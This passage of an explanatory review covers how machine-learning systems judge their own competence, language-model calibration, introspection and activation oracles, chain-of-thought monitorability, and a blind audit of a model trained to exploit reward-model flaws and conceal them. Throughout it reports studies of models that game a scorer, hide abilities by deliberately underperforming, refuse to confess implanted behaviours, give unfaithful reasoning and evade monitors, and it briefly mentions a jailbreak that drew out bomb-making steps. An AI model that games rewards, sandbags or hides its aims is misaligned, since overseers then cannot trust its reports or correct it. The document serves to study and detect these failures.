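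Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes how it works. During training, MindfuL records the conditions and how well the monitored system performed in them. It condenses the sensor data into learned "topics", such as "dark" or "rain". In use, it compares the current mix of topics with past mixes by calculating their relative entropy:

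```
relative entropy = sum over topics of
                   new share * ln(new share / past share)
```

Suppose past driving was 70 per cent "bright", 20 per cent "dark" and 10 per cent "rain". A scene with shares of 60, 25 and 15 per cent scores only 0.02, but one with shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent scores 1.00. MindfuL alerts the operator when the score is statistically significant. It may also detect a damaged sensor, because faulty data make the surroundings look new.

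*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports BAE's tests on a simulated self-driving car. A neural network estimated the distance to obstacles, and the car had to manoeuvre around any within 8 metres. The researchers generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A "strategy" in the table is a group of similar activation patterns in the network.

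| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the monitor identifies the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls within the band it predicts | 80% with a few broad conditions, 99% with the full set |
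| Reliability | How often the network meets the operator's requirements | No figure |

These are good results for a prototype, but the paper gives no figure for whether acting on the warnings prevents collisions, which is what an operator most needs to know. Both researchers worked for BAE, and the paper reports no test on real roads.

Raytheon (2020) described plans for a system that would learn by playing a game repeatedly and recording the conditions and strategies that led to success. Users would then set the conditions for a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and the system would recommend actions and report its competence in those conditions. The announcement contains no results.

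SRI worked on programs that learn by trial and error. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) analysed one that fought battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Its confidence measure runs from −1, when the program gives every action the same probability, to 1, when it puts all the probability on one action. This measures how decisive the program is, not whether it is right. KataGo, the Go program, was also highly confident shortly before losing its rings of stones. Another of SRI's measures, incongruity, compares the program's predictions with what happens next, so it can expose a mistaken prediction only afterwards.

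DARPA's page now marks the programme as complete but lists no results. *CAML* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, describes only the programme's aims. There appears to be no public evaluation of the planned demonstrations on military platforms, or any public account of a military unit using the technology. The work may have gone better than this record suggests.

### When a detector fails silently

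A detector of unfamiliar inputs is also a learned system, with its own gaps. Suppose MindfuL had never learned a topic for fog. It could describe a foggy road only with the topics it had, perhaps as 70 per cent "bright", 20 per cent "dark" and 10 per cent "rain". The relative entropy would then be zero, and the operator would get no alert. Nobody has the correct answers while the system is in use, so the operator may not discover the mistake until the car hits something.

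Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to competence. A network may cope well with a new road, or fail on a familiar one because of an adversarial change too small to affect the topics. An alarm sensitive enough to catch every new condition will probably also go off in many harmless ones, and operators may learn to ignore it.

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) distinguishes an agent's perceived competence from its actual competence. It warns that an agent's self-assessment relies largely on data from its own representation of the task, which may be wrong. Like other tests, testing a detector on conditions kept out of its training covers only conditions that someone has thought of.

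### Calibration and a worked example

A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 answers given with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

```
calibration error = sum over groups of
    share of answers * |average confidence - share correct|
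```

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 (30%) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The calibration error is 0.09. But the model got 67 answers right in total, so it could have reduced the error to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 67 per cent. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that such a model looks well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

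Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One such measure, also used for the pneumonia models, takes pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculates how often the right answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The model in the table scores 0.70, while the model that always states 67 per cent scores 0.50, no better than a coin toss.

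### Language models' stated confidence

*Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), a test of expert-level academic questions, found poor calibration in every model it examined. Some later models do much better, at least on other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some whose answers a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had calibration errors just under 0.07, close to the 0.053 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but smaller model than GPT-5, had an error of 0.344.

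Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to harder work. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) examined a model's confidence on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model solved nine, but its stated chance of success averaged 61.7 per cent, giving a calibration error of 0.513. Its confidence was still useful for choosing which problems to try, because it solved three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80 to 89 per cent and only two of the 42 it rated at 50 to 59 per cent.

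Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but were poor because the estimates were too optimistic. In CAML's terms, such a system would accept missions it should leave to someone else.

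Most users never ask for a percentage and have to judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, with reasoning switched off or set low. Each question also had a version with essential information missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" When information was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time. Across both versions, 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64 against 40 per cent), but wording separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance.

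### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common tests encourage this behaviour. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a chance p of being right can expect to score

```
p - (1 - p)*L
```

Answering is better than abstaining if p, the probability of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. With no penalty, it should always guess, even when it is unlikely to be right, as with a stranger's birthday. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may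 favour models that guess.

A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested a simple remedy on four models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions but also cut correct answers from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer going by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

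The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. All four models abstained more when they were offered more credit for it. But with penalties equivalent to three or nine points, each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores can make a more cautious method look worse, but it doesn't show how much of today's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. The fivefold difference in calibration error between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite suggests that other factors matter too. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how certain they need an answer to be.

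### Training models to report uncertainty

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' activations, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence followed the signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training for calibration, the model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

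Such training can still leave silent failures. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a commercial model trained to choose from a list of labels and give calibrated probabilities. Its median calibration error across 15 tasks was 0.157. Three Claude models had lower median errors, the best being 0.066, although they had no specialised interface and simply gave their confidence as a number. When Jev's confidence was at least 90 per cent, its median accuracy was 81.5 per cent.

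Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which items to pass to a language model. Passing on only the low-confidence ones gave results at least as good as using the language model for everything, at a quarter to half the cost. But when the task was to classify empathy in conversations between people offering each other support, Jev was right on only 38.3 per cent of the items it was confident about, close to chance. Its calibration error on that task was 0.538, against 0.063 on a task about Indian English dialect. The researchers could tell the two tasks apart in this way only because they had human labels to check the answers against.

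## Language models trained to describe what they have learned

A confidence score covers a single answer. Users may also want to know how a language model tends to behave, such as whether it takes risks or abandons a correct answer when someone disagrees, and they can ask it. Models can sometimes describe habits that researchers have deliberately trained into them, and extra training makes these descriptions more accurate. But when nobody has deliberately trained in the behaviour, models' descriptions have so far been very poor predictors of what they do.

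### How researchers check a self-report

A language model's fluent answer is weak evidence by itself of what the model has learned. Language models learn from text in which people describe themselves and discuss AI, so a model can produce a plausible self-description unrelated to its own behaviour. Developers also train models to give answers that people like, which may favour flattering ones.

Researchers get around this by creating cases in which they know the right answer. They fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, until it has a particular habit. The examples demonstrate the habit without naming it. They then ask the model about itself and compare its answer with the habit. They also question the original model, in case it gives the same answer without having the habit.

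That second step is necessary because a report can be accurate by luck. Suppose someone sticks a label reading "A or B" on the small landing-gear network from the first section. The label is correct at first, but it would stay the same if retraining gave the network a different rule. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) calls a report grounded if it would change when the thing it describes changed. Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could have inferred by reading its own earlier output, since a user could make the same inference.

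### Describing an implanted habit

In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 on examples of risky choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although the examples had never described them that way. Researchers call this behavioural self-awareness. Like evaluation awareness, the term does not imply consciousness.

The effect may have a simple cause. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest sets of extra weights that can be added to a model, is enough to produce it. Adding one fixed pattern to the activations reproduced the full change in behaviour. The patterns differed between subjects, so there was no sign of a general ability for introspection. Perhaps the change that makes a model prefer risky options also makes it prefer words like "bold" when it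 describes itself. Such a report would still be grounded in what the model learned, but nobody could rely on it for more complicated habits.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) tested whether a model's self-reports change when its behavior worsens and again when it is repaired. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The researchers induced this fault in versions of GPT-4.1, then reversed it with further training. The faulty versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions rated themselves. This rules out a fixed self-description, but a model that has learned to give harmful answers may also give them about itself, so the ratings do not establish that it detected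 its own fault.

### Injecting a concept into a model's activations

Lindsey tested something more immediate, whether a model can report a change in its activations while it is running. For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents the concept, and Lindsey added it to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought:

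```
pattern for "dust" = activations for "Tell me about dust"
                     - average activations for other words
new activations    = activations + strength * pattern
```

Injecting a concept is the reverse of the method Anthropic used to suppress test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and gave a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, which by the 3/p rule supports a false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent.

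To test whether the injections simply made the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections often produced garbled text. When Lindsey injected 100 random patterns at a higher strength, the model reported detecting 9, but the words it named had no apparent connection with one another. Even in successful trials, the model described how the injected thought felt, adding details that Lindsey could not verify and thought might be invented.

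Critics have focused on whether models can identify the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a model may detect that something is unusual and then guess the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gives evidence that the model has access to some information about the concept. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model to pick it from a list of nine. The text was the same with or without the injection, so it contained no clue. Perfect answers would convey about 3.17 bits of information, and the model's answers conveyed between 0.52 and 1.66 bits, depending on the conditions. However, the injections also disturbed the model's answers to unrelated confusing questions.

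Models may be able to do more than Lindsey's tests showed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing the patterns involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50 per cent, and adding a specially trained pattern improved it by about 75 per cent. The ability appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Such a detector is useful for assurance mainly when it reports an injection. Suppose a model detects 20 per cent of injections and never gives a false alarm, and that half of the trials contain an injection. A positive report then means there was certainly an injection, but a negative report lowers the chance of one only from 50 to 44 per cent. Injections are also artificial, and nobody has shown how well the result applies to states that arise in ordinary use.

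### Training a model to explain its own computations

Developers can train models to explain themselves better if they have correct explanations to train on. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, obtained these from experiments on the model being explained. In one task, they ran the model on a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" to see whether the hint changed the answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be.

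In a second task, the copy had to predict the effect of replacing some of the model's activations with those from a different sentence. For example, activations from a sentence about Rome might change the model's completion of "Paris is the capital of" from "France" to "Italy". The table shows how often each explainer's predictions about Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, were completely right.

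| Explainer | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training made a very large difference, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, a model's ability to use information about itself that other models lack. But in a third task, which was to describe what particular patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations represent, the closely related Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. A much larger Llama model did worse on most measures. An explainer may only need activations similar to those of the model it explains.

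The researchers retrained the explainer and left the original model unchanged, so these explanations are not strictly self-reports. This is useful in practice because a developer can improve the explanations without altering the system they describe. Li and colleagues still advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Putting activations into words

Other researchers train a second model to answer any question about the first one's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from one model into the input of another, the oracle, followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" They trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the first model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to predict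 the words before or after a passage.

They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets. Twenty of these models played a game in which they gave hints about a word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. On models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, it was right 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent. These results are an achievement because the oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, but it was still wrong about four times in five on the word game.

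Another test used models that had learned facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. The oracles were given activations from a text containing only a person's name. Those for models with public weights answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. The models with public weights could themselves answer more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these facts, so their oracles missed much that a user could have learned by asking the models directly. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often give wrong answers without expressing doubt, because nobody trained them to report uncertainty.

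*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that even a correct answer may not draw on hidden information, because an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. It proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but says the largest gains are likely to come from a better basic training task.

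A natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers at all. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, it consists of two models that train together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description:

```
description        = describer(activation)
rebuilt activation = rebuilder(description)
goal: make the rebuilt activation match the original
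```

A good match shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it explains the activation, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism in its title. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple classifiers were still better than the describer at sorting the same activations into categories.

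The descriptions carry some meaning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations by adding and subtracting the patterns for different words, as in an analogy. The descriptions usually included the word that completed the analogy, but seldom the one the researchers had subtracted. An auditor reading them would learn part of what the activation contained and have no warning that something was missing.

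### Putting weight changes into words

Activations show what a model computes for one input, but a learned behaviour is stored in the weights and may appear only on rare inputs. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed diff interpretation tuning to describe what fine-tuning has changed. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of them. Adding the adapter to a version makes that version name its topic when asked.

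On the remaining 100 versions of Qwen3-4B, answers scored an average of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Another adapter, trained to summarise news stories that a model had learned, scored 4.22. But when the researchers gave each adapter the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, so neither had learned to describe weight changes in general.

The method also could not find the secret codes. An adapter trained to report them failed on all 100 test versions of each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be like recovering a password from a program that can only check it, though they call this speculative. An auditor might therefore discover a model's hidden behaviour without learning what triggers it.

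In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach by training an adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with a wide range of implanted behaviours. They then trained it further to favour accurate reports over invented ones. In tests with smaller models, accuracy on new behaviours of kinds seen in training rose with model size, from 37.7 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 per cent at 14 billion.

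The hardest test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave in concerning ways, such as subtly promoting one country's interests, and not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, using the adapter as an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 per cent of runs, against 53 per cent with the next best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that examined activations or weights. This scoring is generous because the other nine guesses can be wrong without penalty. A developer who had to investigate every guess would spend most of the time on wrong ones.

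False alarms are a serious limitation. Shenoy and colleagues tried a version of the adapter on two models trained to hide some of their abilities by deliberately underperforming. It reported underperformance in 33.0 per cent of answers from these models, and in 15.8 per cent of answers from models without that behaviour. Suppose one model in 20 underperforms deliberately. A single positive answer then raises the probability from 5 per cent to only about 10 per cent:

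```
0.05*0.330 / (0.05*0.330 + 0.95*0.158) = 0.10
```

Asking more questions would help, but less than if the answers were independent, because an adapter that is wrong about a model may repeat its mistake. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these two models reliably, so even a weak signal is progress.

The adapter was also better at naming behaviours than at finding the reason for them. One model had learned dozens of behaviours that served the single hidden aim of exploiting flaws in an automated scoring system. The adapter reported 16 of the 52 behaviours the researchers checked, but it never reported the aim.

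### Visible reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users often read these steps as an account of how the model reached its answer, which makes them another kind of self-report. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, the steps can help the model work out the answer, but they may still omit something that influenced it.

Researchers can also test this with hints. If adding a hint changes a model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models failed to mention hints that had determined their answers. Li and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, without additional training, whether removing a hint would change its answer. Removing the hint changed the answer in roughly half the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent.

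A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help catch misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the reasoning to tell that a model is doing something dangerous. If a model writes down a plan to delete a file, a monitor can detect the plan even if the model omits why it chose it. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

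This advantage may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding reasoning for how it looks could make it less faithful. Rewarding only the final answer could have a similar effect, because a model typically uses many of the same weights to write the reasoning and the answer. Longer training by trial and error might also make the reasoning less readable.

An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out detailed intermediate steps, according to the Russian business publication Инк. The study linked this loss of transparency to the models' growing abilities, as well as to their design, training methods and efforts to save computing. Earlier OpenAI work found that a smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is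 easier to monitor but needs more computing, so developers have a financial reason to choose the larger, less transparent model.

The study did not treat a model's control over its written reasoning as proof of deception. In some tests, models with more control were no better at evading a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

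### Behaviour that nobody implanted

When researchers implant a behaviour in a model, they can check the model's self-report against a known fact, which answers the objection that such reports are invented. But implanted behaviours may be unusually easy to report. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one narrow habit leaves strong traces in a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken such traces by mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data, but they acknowledge that real training changes a model in many more ways at once. An implanted habit can also be described in one sentence, whereas a natural tendency may depend on circumstances that nobody has identified.

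Shenoy and colleagues measured part of this difference using two behaviours, excessive praise for the work of Anthropic's researchers and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. An adapter trained before the behaviours were added reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers, compared with 8 and 10 per cent for an adapter trained on a model that already had them. Neither model had reported the behaviours without an adapter, so some of the ability carried over. But on the ordinary base model, many of the reported behaviours were false and came from the adapter's training examples.

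Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-reports without implanting anything. They measured 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, on nine sets of tests covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking rules. One set measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user disagreed. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in pattern, and 0 means the predictions are no help.

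| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
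| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped, but asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Given the last three rows, the correlation of 0.24 more likely reflects general knowledge of how AI systems behave than self-knowledge. The larger, newer models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

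On some tests, all the models did poorly on the same subjects, so there was little model-specific variation for self-reports to capture. On others, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, but the self-reports still didn't reflect it. The one consistent effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was to lower models' estimates of the rate of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points. This is the bias one would expect if training had taught them to present themselves well.

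These models had not received introspection adapters, so the results do not rule out that models trained to report on themselves would do better. Blandfort and Pawar did fine-tune models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions about the recorded behaviour, but the gains did not transfer broadly. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so each fine-tuned model was partly describing its earlier behaviour.

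## A blind audit: looking inside a model for a hidden objective

Because language models describe their own tendencies poorly, developers also audit them. Auditors look for unwanted behaviour and its cause, using whatever access they have to a model's outputs, activations and training data. If they find nothing, either the model has no fault or they missed one, and it is hard to tell which. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams, who did not know what it was, to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only exchange messages with the model.

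Tools that look inside a model did less well in later tests on many more models. They exposed some hidden behaviours, but cleverly chosen prompts exposed more.

### Training a model to exploit its scorer

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes. Marks and colleagues turned a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, into an extreme case of this.

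*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these flaws and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal them when asked.

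The researchers left some of the flaws out of the model's training. One was reward models' supposed preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem itself. The model still wrote more of these verses as its training on other flaws continued. It had therefore learned a general strategy of doing whatever reward models were said to like, not just a list of habits. To succeed, a team had to identify this strategy, and noticing a habit such as adding chocolate was not enough.

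### What the four teams could use

Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden objective. The three with access to its weights and training data all found it. Between them, they used interpretability tools, searches of the training data and unusual ways of prompting the model. The fourth team had only an ordinary customer's access and did not find it.

One of the prompting methods had the model write the user's next message in a conversation. The researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective in its own replies, but the messages it wrote as the user could still reveal it.

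Four teams are too few to show which kind of access mattered most. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so it could have failed because it lacked either one, or because of its members' skill. The same people also can't repeat the experiment, since they now know the hidden objective.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The main interpretability tool in the audit was the sparse autoencoder. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to read one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let x be the list of activations at one point in a text and d1 to dm the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. In the standard version:

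```
strength_i  = max(0, encoder_i · x + bias_i)
rebuilt x   = b + strength_1*d1 + ... + strength_m*dm

training loss = |x - rebuilt x|^2
                + λ * (strength_1 + ... + strength_m)
```

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first part of the loss is large if the rebuilt activations are inaccurate, and the second is large if the sum uses many directions or large strengths. Training adjusts the encoders, biases and directions over a large amount of text, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity.

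Suppose a model has only two activations and the dictionary has three directions: d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). Let b be 0 and λ be 0.1. The table compares four ways to represent the activations (1.2, 1.6).

| Strengths of d1, d2, d3 | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

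Using d3 alone incurs a smaller penalty than combining d1 and d2, although either option can rebuild the activations exactly. The loss is lowest when the strength of d3 is slightly understated, so the penalty introduces a small error even when d3 is used alone.

The autoencoder produces directions without labels, so researchers read the texts where a direction's strength is high and choose a label, such as "chocolate" or "flaws in reward models". A labelled direction is one kind of feature, the term used earlier for the patterns Anthropic suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A label can leave out some of what a feature responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

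### The hidden objective in the model's activations

After the audit, Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model with a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which uses a sparse dictionary to reproduce the calculations in a model's layers. One of its 10 million features represented the reward-model flaws described in the fictional study. This feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tested on ordinary subjects. When they presented the same questions as plain text, outside a conversation, it was active for only one.

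They then suppressed this feature and several related ones to see whether the features affected the model's answers. The table's row for the extra verse gives the model's probability of starting one. The other two rows come from 50 continuations of an answer about law schools.

| Exploit | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Tells the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
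| Tells the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the features helped to cause the behaviour. The features explained only part of the chocolate habit. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient in a soup, suppressing the features changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", but most of the support for "chocolate" came from elsewhere in the network. Training had apparently also created a direct habit of recommending chocolate, separate from the general objective. Removing the objective might therefore leave some of the habits in place.

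Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for. An auditor who didn't know this would have to pick out a handful of features from 10 million. The researchers suggest starting with features active in every conversation. That would have worked here, but it might miss a fault that appears only in rare situations.

### Training data, internals and questions

Researchers need to run the audit many times to tell how much each tool contributes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes doing this with AI agents, which can start afresh on every attempt. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and it needed both the interpretability tools and the data search to succeed. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to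 42 per cent.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier interpretability tools had helped auditors trace the model's odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Without access to that data, an AI auditor with those tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. With natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time.

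In the original game, auditors used the sparse autoencoder mainly to find where to look, and learned what the objective was from the training documents. This is still useful to a developer, who has the training data, but much less so to a customer or regulator who doesn't. The method also depended on the model having learned its objective from documents that described it openly. A fault that emerges from ordinary training may have no such source.

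The AI agents are an imperfect substitute for human auditors. They sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, and Anthropic developed its 2025 agents on the same model it used to test them.

### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. An attribution graph diagrams how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt.

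In their simplest example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". A more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributed to the original answer alongside the two-step reasoning.

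Another graph showed that one of the model's explanations was unfaithful. The researchers asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out, and told it that a person had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out steps that led to 4. The graph showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it, which a reader could not have told from the written steps alone.

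The graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then captured just a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs describe a simplified replacement for the model, so researchers have to confirm each finding by intervening in the original. The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, which was central to one of the cases in the paper, a trick that got the model to start giving bomb-making instructions.

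### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

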